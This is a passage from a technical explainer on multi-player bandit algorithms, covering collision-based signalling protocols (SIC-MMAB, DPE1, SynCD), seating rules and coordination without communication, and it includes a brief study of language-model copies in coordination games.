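If all players have found the same M arms and the right M, they lose nothing after the seating. The length of the exploration depends on a number ε below the gap, which the players must know in advance, and on the accepted chance of failure δ:

$$T_0=\max\left\{\frac{16K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4K^2}{\delta},\;\; 50K^2\log\frac4\delta\right\}.$$

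The first expression ensures that every player ranks the arms correctly, and the second ensures that every player estimates M correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected regret is then at most $MT_0+2e^2M^2$, however large T is.

This constant is large. On the running example, with ε just under 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the exploration lasts about 8,200 rounds and loses 10,200 units of reward. If the players know only that the gap exceeds 0.1, it lasts 74,000 rounds. Fixing δ at 0.01 also leaves a 1% chance of an error that reduces reward in every remaining round. Setting δ to 1/T makes the effect of that risk on expected regret negligible, but the regret then grows logarithmically with T again. At T = 100,000, the exploration takes 16,100 rounds and loses 20,100 units, about 700 times the minimum loss with a controller.

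Rosenski and colleagues used a much shorter exploration of 3,000 rounds in all their experiments. With six players, ten arms and 50,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, their algorithm's regret stopped growing after the exploration. They compared it with MEGA, a 2014 algorithm by Orly Avner and Shie Mannor in which players explore less over time and avoid an arm for a random period after a collision. MEGA's regret kept growing even though Rosenski and colleagues gave it the exact gap, because its players never quite stop exploring and colliding.

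Much of the loss during exploration comes from collisions that players would avoid by settling on different arms early. Hanawal and Darak (2018), in a paper also called *Multi-Player Bandits*, have the players settle on different arms among all K at the start, then explore by moving up one arm per round. On the running example with δ = 0.01, their formulas give about 1,160 rounds instead of 8,200.

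In this algorithm, the players never calculate M. After the exploration, each player tries to move to a better arm. A player holding the i-th best arm tries the next better one for i − 1 rounds. If it does not collide, it takes that arm and tries the next better one. If it collides, it returns to the arm it held and stays there permanently.

The waiting time prevents two players from claiming the same arm. The player on the second-best arm needs one round to test the best arm and perhaps another to return, so the player behind it must find the second-best arm empty for two rounds before taking it. When no player can move to a better arm, the M players occupy the top M arms. Hanawal and Darak still need a lower bound on the gap to set the length of exploration.

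### Learning and sitting at the same time

Exploring for a fixed time wastes rounds on clearly poor arms that UCB would soon drop. Besson and Kaufmann therefore combined UCB with Musical Chairs in an algorithm called MCTopM. The players need to know M but not the gap. In each round, a player computes the kl-UCB index of every arm from the underlying rewards it has sensed and identifies its current top M, the M arms with the highest indices. It then follows one of three rules.

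- If its arm is no longer in its current top M, it gives up its seat, if it has one, and draws a new arm from that set. It only considers arms whose index was no higher than that of its old arm one round earlier.
- If its arm is still in the set but it has no seat and has just collided, it draws again from the whole set.
- Otherwise it stays where it is, and that arm is now its seat.

Under the first rule, a player who leaves an arm moves only to an arm whose index has just overtaken that of the arm they left. This can't happen often, because two arms' indices cross only about log T times while the player learns which arm is better.

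No two seated players share an arm, so every collision involves a player without a seat. After the start of the game, a player loses its seat only when the arm drops out of the player's current top M, which happens about log T times. The other M − 1 players cannot cover all M arms in that set, so each draw finds a free arm with probability at least 1/M, and a spell of collisions lasts at most M rounds on average. The number of collisions, the number of moves and the regret all grow like log T. The limit on moves is useful for radios, since changing channel uses energy.

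The constant in the collision bound grows like M³, while the one for RhoRand grows exponentially in M. The bound is still too large to be a useful prediction at ordinary horizons. In the running example, three players make 300,000 choices over 100,000 rounds, and the bound allows 64,000 of those choices to collide.

In Besson and Kaufmann's test with six players and nine arms, MCTopM clearly beat RhoRand over 1,000 runs of 5,000 rounds. Selfish also beat RhoRand in this test. MCTopM's regret grew at the rate of M times the centralised bound. RandTopM, a variant without seats whose players redraw after every collision, beat RhoRand too. Neither MCTopM nor RandTopM uses places in the ordering, so players need not agree on which of the top arms is best. In another 500 simulations, each with new random means, MCTopM had the lowest regret in most cases, and its lead over RhoRand grew with the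 number of players.

Musical Chairs and MEGA did poorly in these comparisons, but Besson and Kaufmann also found them hard to tune. MEGA has five parameters, and the exploration time of Musical Chairs depends on a gap that players normally don't know.

Under statistic sensing, two MCTopM players who draw the same arm in a round when its underlying reward is 0 do not notice the collision. Both would conclude that they have a seat, and would then ignore all further collisions there. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that players see collisions in every round. With statistic sensing, a player should claim a seat only after a round in which the arm's underlying reward was nonzero and the player received it.

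| Rule | Must know in advance | Must observe | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoRand (Anandkumar and colleagues) | M | underlying reward; collisions when it is positive | order log T |
| RhoRand with a rising guess of M | T | the same | slightly above log T |
| Explore, then Musical Chairs (Rosenski and colleagues) | lower bound on the gap | collisions, received reward | constant, with probability 1 − δ |
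| Seats first, then moving up (Hanawal and Darak) | lower bound on the gap | collisions, received reward | constant, with probability 1 − δ |
| MCTopM (Besson and Kaufmann) | M | underlying reward, every collision | order log T |

### Seats in a continuous space

Seating also works when players choose from a continuum instead of a list, for example when drones choose where to fly. In the model of Chakraborty and colleagues, an option is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and the mean rewards of two points differ by at most L times the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). The cube consists of K cells, and players who choose points in the same cell collide and receive 0. All players know M, the cells and an upper bound on L. Ideally, they occupy the M cells with the highest peaks in mean reward, one player per cell, and each player chooses the best point in its cell.

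The players first test the centres of random cells and rule out the cells that cannot be among the best. They then sample a fine grid of points in the remaining cells, because a cell with a mediocre centre may have a sharp peak near its edge. Each player picks the M cells with the highest guaranteed peaks, and the players use Musical Chairs to settle on different cells among them. Each player then runs an ordinary single-player algorithm alone in its cell.

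Seating the players adds a one-time regret of order M². Learning inside the cells adds regret of order $M\,T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in T. With d = 1 and T = 100,000, $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ is about 2,150, so seating three players adds little regret by comparison.

The guarantee requires all players to pick the same M cells. They do so if the worst of these cells is better than every other cell by a known margin, which is again a gap condition. Chakraborty and colleagues remove this condition by adding other assumptions, including a public schedule that the players follow.

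### Copies of one language model

The symmetry problem is purest when the players are copies of the same program. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether copies of one language model can take different roles without communicating. The test is a one-shot game rather than a bandit, so copies that make the same choice can't try again, and the model doesn't have to learn the payoffs because its instructions state them.

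One study tested 13 models, two of them commercial (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) and 11 with openly available weights, in about 53,000 games. In the two-player games, each copy knew that the other was the same model, saw a table of payoffs for 2 to 10 actions and returned a probability for each action. The test rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not count as coordination. A score of 1 is the best joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the payoff of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a simple game that rewards only different choices, two copies score 0 by choosing at random.

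Games that reward different choices, which most resemble players choosing arms, were the hardest. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 on them, although they did well in games that reward identical choices. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to reason their way to the same action. The models were free to return equal probabilities, which would have scored 0.

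GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games. Two copies with identical instructions could not do that, because two independent draws from the same distribution over two actions differ at most half of the time. The copies' inputs must have differed, most likely in their positions, or ranks, since the test ran them as Player 1 and Player 2.

Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with two teams of two or three copies each, using only the open models. In one game, both teams earn less as more copies choose the same resource. With two actions, eight of the 11 models scored below the Nash baseline. The best, DeepSeek-R1 14B, scored 0.51, but with three actions it too fell below 0.

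## Sending messages by colliding on purpose

Once players have distinct ranks, they can take turns without colliding. A collision then happens only if a player intends it, so players can use collisions as signals. Boursier and Perchet built SIC-MMAB on this idea. SIC stands for "Synchronisation Involves Communication".

The players can agree in advance on a round in which player 1 sends player 2 one bit. In that round, player 2 pulls its own arm. If player 1 pulls the same arm, player 2 notices the collision and records a 1. If player 1 stays on its own arm, player 2 records a 0. A deliberate collision used to send a bit is called a forced collision. With enough such rounds, player 1 can send any number in binary.

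The messages let the players pool their samples. Over 100,000 rounds, they then need about 60 draws of arm 4 in total, as a controller would, instead of 60 each.

### One number, digit by digit

Suppose player 1 has tried an arm eight times and received a reward of 1 five times. The arm's average reward is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary (1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8). Player 1 sends the three digits after the point to player 2 in three rounds. Each player waits on the arm whose number matches its rank, so player 3, who is not involved, stays on arm 3.

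| Round | Digit | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Expected reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | arm 2 | arm 2 (collision) | arm 3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0 | arm 1 | arm 2 | arm 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | arm 2 | arm 2 (collision) | arm 3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The message loses 3.4 units of reward. Sending a 0 loses no reward here only because the three waiting arms are the best three. If the players waited on the arms with means 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, each 0 would lose 1.1 units.

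SIC-MMAB sends the total reward instead of the average, starting with the lowest digit. Every player knows how often the others have tried each arm, so they can compute the average from the total. Here the total is 5, which is 101 in binary, so the three rounds look the same in either order. All messages in one exchange have the same length, even when a number needs fewer digits, because a player who finished early would no longer be synchronized with the others.

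If rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, a total may not be a whole number, so the sender rounds it at random. For example, it sends 5.3 as 6 with probability 0.3 and as 5 with probability 0.7, which is correct on average. The sender also uses the rounded number in its own calculations, because if it used the exact total, two players could reach different conclusions about the same arm.

### From shared numbers to shared decisions

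SIC-MMAB begins with K log T rounds of Musical Chairs, after which the players convert their seats into ranks. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Exploration. In phase p, each player tries every undecided arm $2^p$ times, moving up one arm per round so that nobody collides.
2. Messages. Each player who is still exploring sends every other such player its total reward on every undecided arm. Each total takes p + 1 digits.
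3. Decisions. All players apply the same test to the same pooled numbers, so they accept and reject the same arms. Each accepted arm goes to one player, who stays on it until round T.

The test gives each arm a range, which is its pooled average plus or minus a margin. For rewards of 0 or 1, the margin is $\sqrt{2\log T/s}$, where s is the number of times the players together have tried the arm. With three players and five arms, the players accept an arm once its range lies above the ranges of two others, because it must then be among the best three. They reject an arm once the ranges of three others lie above its own. The required numbers of other arms, here two and three, shrink as players settle and arms drop out.

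The next table follows the running example at T = 100,000, assuming that the pooled averages equal the true means.

| Phase | Exploration rounds | Message rounds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 310 | 600 | none |
| 6 | 320 | 210 | accept arm 1, reject arm 5 |
| 7 | 384 | 48 | accept arm 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 0 | none |
| 9 | 1,024 | 0 | accept arm 3, reject arm 4 |

After phase 6, player 3 settles on arm 1, and the other two continue with arms 2, 3 and 4. After phase 7, player 2 settles on arm 2. Player 1 then compares arms 3 and 4 by itself and has no other player to inform.

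### What SIC-MMAB loses

In this example, exploration loses about 700 units of reward. The messages lose about 680 more if half the digits are 1s, and the initial seating and ranking lose about 46. The total, about 1,430, is far below the 20,100 units that Rosenski and colleagues' algorithm loses while exploring, but far above the 29 units that a controller must lose.

Nearly half of the loss comes from the messages, but their share shrinks as T grows. Boursier and Perchet prove that the regret is at most

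$$c_1\sum_{k>M}\frac{\log T}{\mu_{(M)}-\mu_{(k)}}\;+\;c_2\,KM\log T\;+\;c_3\,KM^3\log^2\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

where Δ is the gap and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants that do not depend on the problem. (The full statement also caps the first and third terms for very small gaps.) The first term comes from exploration and has the same form as the centralised bound. The second comes from the initial seating.

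The third term comes from the messages. In phase p, at most M players send at most K totals of p + 1 digits to fewer than M others, which takes at most KM²(p + 1) rounds. The players together lose at most M in each round, so over N phases they lose at most about KM³N². The number of samples they need is proportional to log T/Δ², and each phase roughly doubles the number they have, so N grows only like the logarithm of log T/Δ². Squaring the horizon from 100,000 rounds to 10 billion doubles log T and adds about one phase.

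The dependence on M is much worse. Boursier and Perchet point out that M³ can easily exceed log T in a large network, in which case the messages cause more regret than everything else. The players can reduce this regret by electing a leader who collects all totals and tells the others which arms to play. In phase 6 of the example, the other two players would send their totals to the leader in 70 rounds instead of 210, plus a few rounds for the leader's instructions.

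Boursier and Perchet also compared SIC-MMAB with MCTopM, the algorithm by Besson and Kaufmann that combines UCB with seats. They used six players, nine arms and 500,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 200 runs. MCTopM did better when the gaps between arms were large, but SIC-MMAB did better when they were tiny, because its regret grows like 1/Δ as the gap Δ shrinks, while MCTopM's grows like 1/Δ².

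### One leader explores

In SIC-MMAB, all players gather samples and then spend many rounds exchanging them. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Proutiere and colleagues, 2020) avoids this exchange with an algorithm called DPE1 (Decentralized Parsimonious Exploration), in which a single player, the leader, does all the exploring. The other players, called followers, only need to know which arms to play.

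1. The players get ranks, and one of them becomes the leader.
2. The leader keeps a list of the M arms with the highest averages in its own record. All players know the list and take turns on its arms, so nobody collides.
3. The leader sometimes skips its turn on the worst arm of the list and tries an arm outside it. It does so only if that arm's kl-UCB index is higher than the average of the worst listed arm.
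4. When the averages change so much that another arm belongs on the list, the leader tells the followers by colliding with them.

On the running example, the list soon contains arms 1, 2 and 3. When the leader tries arm 4, no follower is there, and arm 3 is empty for one round. The group loses 0.3, as a controller would with the same trial. The leader stops trying arm 4 once that arm's index falls below 0.7. At T = 100,000 this takes about 60 trials, and arm 5 takes 22, as in the centralised lower bound. The leader can reach these numbers using only its own samples.

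To match the bound exactly, the players must also keep their other losses, including those from sending messages, from growing with T. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the first version of the paper, proves that the expected number of changes to the list is finite. Each change takes M − 1 blocks of M + K + 1 rounds. In the running example, this is 18 rounds, and the players lose at most 43 units of reward.

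The reason is that the leader's mistakes quickly become rare. Suppose the leader has n samples each of arm 3 and arm 4, whose means are 0.7 and 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the averages are in the wrong order is at most $e^{-0.09n}$. The sum of these bounds over all n is less than 11, however long the game lasts. If an arm in the true top M drops off the list by chance, its index is very likely to stay above its true mean, so the leader soon tries it again. The sum grows like 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the means, so it is about 10,000 when the gap is 0.01 instead of 0.3.

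The regret from assigning ranks must not grow with T either. In SIC-MMAB, the players run Musical Chairs for K log T rounds because they do not know when each of them has settled on a different arm. In DPE1, they find out through a roll call.

- Players without a seat draw one of the first K − 1 arms, and the next K rounds are the roll call.
- During the roll call, anyone still without a seat waits on arm K.
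- Each seated player visits arm K once, in the round that matches its seat number. A collision there tells it that someone is still standing.
- If there are no collisions, all players stop at the same moment and convert their seats into ranks.

The expected time until everyone is seated is at most M(K − 1)(K + 1)/(K − M) rounds. In the running example, this bound is 36 rounds for any T, and the conversion into ranks takes 8 more.

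The regret of DPE1 on the running example is therefore 2.50 log T plus a remainder that becomes negligible next to log T. Boursier and Perchet state in their survey that the algorithm exactly matches the lower bound when each arm has the same mean for every player, players can sense collisions, and the M-th best arm is strictly better than the next one.

This result describes the regret at very large T. If the messages and the initial ranking together lost 1,000 units, the logarithmic part would be only 29 at T = 100,000, and the regret would not come within 10% of 2.50 log T until log T reached 4,000. The proven upper bound on the number of list changes is of order $K^{3/2}M^2/\Delta^2$, which is about 1,100 on the running example before an unspecified constant factor. The actual number is probably much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

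### Fewer digits and equal shares

Both algorithms treat players unequally. In SIC-MMAB, each player ends up on one arm for good. On the running example, player 3 earns 0.9 per round on arm 1 and player 1 earns 0.7 on arm 3. An equal share would be 0.8, so player 1 falls short by 0.1 per round, or about 10,000 units over 100,000 rounds. In DPE1, the players take turns on the listed arms, but the leader alone bears the loss from exploration. This loss is much smaller, about 29 units on the same example.

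Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, aim to remove both inequalities and shorten the messages. They measure individual regret, the largest amount by which any player falls short of an equal share of the ideal total. In their algorithm, SynCD, all players explore equally and then take turns on the top arms.

SynCD uses fewer rounds for messages in three ways. Players wait until they have on the order of log T samples before they first exchange results. They exchange results again only when the margin around their averages has shrunk by a set factor since the last exchange. After the first exchange, each player sends only the change in its average, without leading zeros, so 000110 becomes 110. Because these messages vary in length, sender and receiver alternate between rounds that carry a digit and rounds in which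 a collision means "end of message".

The total number of exchanges then has a limit that does not depend on T. The later messages also have a bounded average length, about ten digits for three players with the settings that Zhou and colleagues used. Only the first message grows with T. Its sender must describe an average of about log T samples, and the precision that this justifies takes a number of digits proportional to log log T. The loss from messages is therefore of order

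$$M^3\left(K\log\frac1{\Delta_{\min}}+\log\log T\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin by which an arm is inside or outside the top M.

Zhou and colleagues describe SynCD's group regret as near-optimal and its individual regret, which is the group regret divided by M, as optimal. Both claims hold only up to a large constant factor. For each arm outside the top M, the bound on group regret contains the term 32β²(β + 2) log T / Δ, where Δ is that arm's distance from the top M and β controls how rarely the players communicate. Their experiments use β = 4, which makes the factor 3,072. In the running example at T = 100,000, the bound is about 189,000 units out of an ideal total reward of 240,000, so it is almost uninformative at that horizon.

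| Algorithm | Who explores | When players send messages | Loss from messages, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB (Boursier and Perchet) | everyone without a final arm | after every exploration phase | KM³ log²(log T/Δ²) |
| DPE1 (Wang and colleagues) | the leader | when the leader's list changes | $K^{5/2}M^3/\Delta^2$ |
| SynCD (Zhou and colleagues) | everyone | when the margins have shrunk enough, or an arm's status changes | M³(K log(1/Δ) + log log T) |

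Zhou and colleagues ran SynCD, SIC-MMAB and DPE1 20 times each, with 5 players and 10 arms for 50,000 rounds. The arms' means were evenly spaced from 0.9 down to 0.89, so neighbouring arms differed by about 0.0011. DPE1 had the lowest group regret, slightly below SynCD's, and SIC-MMAB had the highest. SynCD had the lowest individual regret. Sending messages added the least regret for DPE1, more for SynCD, and far more for SIC-MMAB. In a further test with different gaps, SynCD again had the lowest individual regret.

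These experiments measure losses from collisions more than they measure learning. To tell the fifth arm from the sixth, players would need about 1.6 million samples of an arm, by the same calculation that gave 60 for arm 4, but the five players make only 250,000 choices in all. Learning the best arms would also save little. Five players who stayed on different arms chosen at random and never sent a message would lose about 0.014 per round, or 700 units over the whole game. That is about as much as 390 collisions, at about 1.8 each. The ranking in this test therefore depends mostly on how many rounds each algorithm uses for messages, and it could be different with larger gaps or a much longer game.

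### The objection that the protocol exploits the model

Boursier and Perchet raised the main objection to SIC-MMAB in the paper that introduced it, where they describe their method as "hacking" the standard model. Players in the model are not supposed to communicate, because communication between devices takes energy and time. But players who share a clock and always notice collisions can still communicate by colliding on purpose. Boursier and Perchet conclude that synchronisation is "basically equivalent to allowing communication", and that researchers should stop assuming it unless they mean to allow communication.

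A clock error of one round can break the protocol. Suppose player 1 sends the total 5, which is 101 in binary, starting with the lowest digit, and player 2's clock is one round late. Player 2 misses the first digit and reads 0, then 1, then a digit that depends on what player 1 does in the following round, so it decodes the total as 2 or 6. If the wrong total leads player 2 to keep an arm that the others have rejected, its next exploration phase is longer than theirs, and from then on the players send and listen at different times. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* also describes the global clock as critical for such protocols. A central device that can keep all the clocks in a network in step could often assign the arms as well, and then the players would not need to send messages by colliding.

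The players must also detect collisions with certainty. In the running example, SIC-MMAB sends 858 digits. If the players misread one digit in 1,000, the chance that all of them arrive correctly is 42%. If they misread one in 100, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. A wrong last digit barely changes an average, but a wrong first digit can change a total by half of its range. An error also affects only one receiver, so the others do not know that it happened.

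Sending messages by collision can take many rounds in networks of realistic size. With 20 players and 50 arms, the first exploration phase of SIC-MMAB takes 100 rounds, and sending the results takes 20 × 19 × 50 × 2 = 38,000. DPE1 needs only 1,349 rounds to announce one change to the list, but the upper bound on the number of changes grows like 1/Δ², so it is 900 times larger for a gap of 0.01 than for 0.3. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their communication overhead, which grows like KM³, can become a bottleneck, and they attribute this to the forced collisions.

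Some algorithms with excellent guarantees perform poorly in practice, and Boursier and Perchet, in their survey, take this as a sign that the model is badly designed. They suggest that K and M matter as much as T in radio networks, but the theory mostly studies what happens as T grows.

### The case for it

The protocol follows the rules of the model. A player that gives up 1.7 units in one round to earn more later is making the same trade as a player that tries an uncertain arm. SIC-MMAB and DPE1 also showed that, with a shared clock and reliable collision sensing, choosing arms separately does not in itself add much regret, at least for large T. If players in another version of the model must lose more than a central controller, the reason has to be a missing clock, a missing signal or some other missing piece of coordination.

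Messages are also more useful when an arm's mean reward differs between players. To find the best assignment, players then need to know each arm's mean reward for the others, which they probably cannot learn without exchanging information. BEACON, an algorithm for this setting, relies on the same coded collisions.

Players can also communicate through collisions without being able to detect them with certainty. Gan's method works when players see only their own rewards and an adversary, who fixes all rewards in advance, can set an arm's reward to 0 for as long as it likes. The sender uses a random combination of the message's digits to decide whether to join the receiver on an arm. A positive reward proves that the sender stayed away, which gives the receiver one equation about the message, while a reward of 0 gives it no information. The receiver solves for the message once it has enough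 equations.

An adversary who blocks the messages with zero rewards also reduces what the players could have earned, which limits the regret. Gan's proof, formalised in the proof checker Lean, shows that the regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. This result refutes a 2020 conjecture by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ was unavoidable even for two players.

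Gan's algorithm is far from practical. With five arms, three players and 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 1.8 million, ignoring a constant factor, which is more than seven times the 240,000 the players could earn at most. The players also need a public table whose number of entries grows like $T^{9/2}$. They still need a shared clock, distinct labels and knowledge of K, M and T, so the result addresses the objection about detection but not the one about synchronisation.

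## Sharing the best arms with no messages and almost no collisions

Players can also ignore collisions. Suppose they know M and already have ranks from 1 to M, for example because a manufacturer numbered the devices. Each player decides using only the rewards from its own choices, so it has to explore for itself. The players avoid choosing the same arm only if they separately reach compatible conclusions about the arms.

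### Taking turns by rank

The oldest solution is Liu and Zhao's rotation. Each player orders the arms by its own estimates and cycles through its best M, starting at the position given by its rank. With three players, player 1 chooses its best arm in round 1, its second-best in round 2 and its third-best in round 3. Player 2 starts with its second-best arm and player 3 with its third-best. If all three order the arms correctly, they never collide, and on the running example each earns an equal share of 0.8 per round.

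A player finds the best arm with an ordinary single-player rule. To find the second-best, it removes the arm it judged best and runs another copy of the rule on the rest. The removed arm can vary, so the player keeps a separate copy for each possibility. With five arms and three players, that makes 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 copies per player. Liu and Zhao prove that the group's regret grows like log T if the single-player rule's regret does, even if different players use different rules.

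The weakness is that the players must agree on the order of the top arms, although the order doesn't affect the ideal total. Suppose player 2 ranks arm 2 above arm 1, and the other two rank them correctly. Player 2 then collides with player 1 on arm 1 in round 1 and with player 3 on arm 2 in round 3, so two rounds out of three lose 1.7 units each. On the running example, Liu and Zhao's regret bound is about 1,290 log T, or 14,800 units at T = 100,000, and 88% of it comes from learning the order of arms 1, 2 and 3.

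Rotation depends on the common clock as much as messages do. If player 2's clock is one round late, player 2 makes the same choices as player 1, and the two collide in every round.

### Alternate Exploration

Boursier and Perchet's Alternate Exploration rule removes the need to agree on the order. It adapts the leader's behaviour in DPE1, but every player explores for itself. The players need statistic sensing so that collisions don't distort their averages.

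1. Every M rounds, a player lists the M arms with the highest averages and sorts them by arm number.
2. It takes turns on the listed arms, starting at the place that its rank gives it.
3. When its turn comes on the listed arm with the lowest average, it checks whether any unlisted arm has a kl-UCB index at least as high as that average. If so, it tosses a coin, and on heads it tries one of those arms instead.

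Two players who have found the same M arms have the same list, even if they disagree about which of those arms is best. In the running example, every player's list is soon 1, 2, 3. Only one player at a time has its turn on arm 3, so that player can try arms 4 and 5 without causing collisions.

Each player explores for itself, so the leading term of the regret is M times the centralised bound. No rule that ignores collisions can achieve a smaller leading term.

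The leading term leaves out the rounds in which players have different lists. Boursier and Perchet bound the expected number of rounds in which a player has a wrong list or a poor estimate by

$$8MK^2\left(6K+\frac{1}{\delta^2}\right),$$

where δ must be less than half the smallest difference between neighbouring means. On the running example this is about 258,000 rounds per player, which is longer than the game. The bound is crude, since players with even modest samples rarely confuse an arm of mean 0.7 with one of mean 0.4. But the growth like 1/δ² is real when the M-th best arm and the next one are almost equal.

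### What a near-tie does

In a small example, two players share three arms with means 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6968. Arms 1 and 3 differ by about 1/√T for T = 100,000. The highest expected total reward is 1.6 per round. Both players soon learn that arm 2 is the best, but they have to guess which of the other two is second best.

Suppose player 1 lists arms 1 and 2, and player 2 lists arms 2 and 3. In the first round of the cycle, player 1 takes the first arm on its list and player 2 takes the second arm on its list, so they choose arms 1 and 3. In the next round, both choose arm 2, the best arm, and collide. This happens every second round, and each collision loses the whole 1.6.

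A player needs about 1/g² samples to order two arms whose means differ by g, and here 1/g² is the length of the game. At the end, after trying each of the two arms about 25,000 times, a player still has them in the wrong order with probability 22%. Over the whole game, the players disagree about the order in about 42% of the rounds, and the collisions on arm 2 lose about 33,000 units, a fifth of the ideal total. Two players who settled on arms 2 and 3 without learning anything would lose only 316 units.

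Boursier and Perchet acknowledge in their survey that Alternate Exploration has this problem when the gap is close to 0. In the worst case, its regret grows in proportion to T.

The other two near-ties in this small case cause no collisions. If arm 1 is clearly the best and arms 2 and 3 are nearly equal, each player's list is either 1, 2 or 1, 3. Arm 1 is always first and arms 2 and 3 can only be second, so the players don't collide even if their lists differ. The same is true if arm 3 is clearly the best and arms 1 and 2 are nearly equal.

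### A random threshold

Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, show that players can still collide if they treat arms as equal when their averages are closer than some threshold and use a fixed rule for ties. The problem arises when the gap between two arms is close to the threshold. Suppose player 1 takes the lowest-numbered arm that could be the best, and player 2 takes the highest-numbered arm that could be second-best. Let arm 2 be better than arm 1 by almost exactly the threshold, and arm 3 much worse. If player 1 sees a clear winner while player 2 sees a tie between arms 1 and 2, both play arm 2 and collide.

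To make the threshold random, the players agree before the game on a random number between 0 and $T^{-1/5}$, which is 0.1 for T = 100,000. They explore for $T^{4/5}$ = 10,000 rounds, after which their averages are off by about 0.01. They can disagree only if the threshold is within about 0.01 of the true difference, which has a probability of roughly 10%.

Exploration adds about 10,000 to the regret, and so does treating arms up to 0.1 apart as equal. The risk of collisions adds another 10,000 on average. The total regret is of order $T^{4/5}$, which is far above √T = 316, but it grows more slowly than T whatever the means are.

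### Two players and three arms on a clock face

Bubeck and Budzinski reduce the regret to √(T log T) with a geometric construction. They first study a simplified game in which each player sees a fresh reward from all three arms in every round, so no player has to explore. Coordinating is still hard because the players see different rewards.

A player's three averages are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Adding the same number to all three doesn't change which arms are best, so only the point's position relative to the cube's diagonal matters, and we can draw that position on a flat clock face. All three arms are equal at the centre, the distance from the centre measures how much they differ, and the direction gives their order.

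- Between 10 and 2 o'clock, the best two arms are 1 and 3.
- Between 2 and 6 o'clock, they are 1 and 2. The means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 lie at 3 o'clock.
- Between 6 and 10 o'clock, they are 2 and 3.

On each boundary, one arm is clearly the best and the other two are tied. The best arm is arm 1 at 2 o'clock, arm 2 at 6 o'clock and arm 3 at 10 o'clock.

Two players with slightly different estimates can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. To avoid a collision, the same player must hold the best arm on both sides while the other switches between the tied arms. Otherwise both players could choose the best arm at once. Each of the three arms is best at one boundary, and there are only two players, so one player must hold the best arm at two boundaries. Say player 2 holds arm 1 at 2 o'clock and arm 2 at 6 o'clock. Somewhere between these boundaries the players must swap arms 1 and 2, and a direct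 swap risks a collision.

Bubeck and Budzinski place the swap at a random hour between 2 and 6. Both players know this hour. On each side of the swap is a thin strip in which player 1 switches to arm 3.

| Direction of the estimates | Best two arms | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 2 o'clock | 1 and 3 | arm 3 | arm 1 |
| 2 o'clock to the first strip | 1 and 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 |
| strip before the cut | 1 and 2 | arm 3 | arm 1 |
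| strip after the cut | 1 and 2 | arm 3 | arm 2 |
| second strip to 6 o'clock | 1 and 2 | arm 1 | arm 2 |
| 6 to 10 o'clock | 2 and 3 | arm 3 | arm 2 |

From each row to the next, and from the last row back to the first, only one player changes arms, and never to the arm the other player holds. Two players in the same region or neighbouring regions therefore cannot collide. In round t each strip is $w_t = 16\sqrt{\log T/t}$ wide, and regions that would make the players collide are at least $w_t$ apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two players' estimates stay less than $w_t$ apart throughout the game with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

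The near-tie with means 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6968 lies just before 6 o'clock. Player 2 plays arm 2 on both sides of that boundary. Player 1 plays whichever of arms 1 and 3 looks better to it, and loses 0.0032 each time it picks the wrong one. This adds up to at most 316 units over the whole game, compared with about 33,000 for the rotation. The players lose more only if the random cut falls close to 6 o'clock.

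This safety lowers the players' reward in the strips. For example, means of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 lie at 4 o'clock. If the cut is also near 4 o'clock, player 1 plays arm 3 and the players lose 0.3 per round, even though they may know that arm 3 is the worst. With strips 0.02 wide, about 8% of the possible cuts are close enough to cause this, so the expected loss is 0.023 per round.

This is about the width of a strip, and the same holds elsewhere on the clock face. Further from the centre, a bad choice loses more, but a random cut is less likely to pass within a strip's width of the point, and the two effects cancel. Adding up the widths over T rounds gives a regret of at most 320√(T log T).

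The random cut relies on shared randomness, a sequence of random numbers that all players know in advance. If the cut were always at 4 o'clock, players facing means of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would lose 0.3 in every round. Letting each player choose a random cut privately would not help either, because the players would swap at different places. Bubeck and Budzinski can avoid shared randomness in the real game only by allowing some collisions.

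In the real game the players see only the result of the arm they choose, so they must also coordinate their exploration. Bubeck and Budzinski add a zone around each boundary and let the players act in blocks of four rounds. Near 2 o'clock, for example, player 1 plays arms 2 and 3 while player 2 stays on arm 1, and then they swap roles. Each player thus samples every arm still in doubt. The regret is at most $2^{20}\sqrt{T\log T}$, and with probability at least 1 − 1/T the players never collide.

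The factor $2^{20}$ is about a million, and the bound falls below the total reward that two players could earn only after roughly 10 trillion rounds. The bound's growth in T is more informative. For the simplified game, Bubeck and Budzinski prove that no strategy can do better than order √(T log T). A lone player can achieve order √T, so the extra factor of √log T comes from the need to coordinate. This factor is small, about 3.4 at T = 100,000.

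### Any number of players and arms

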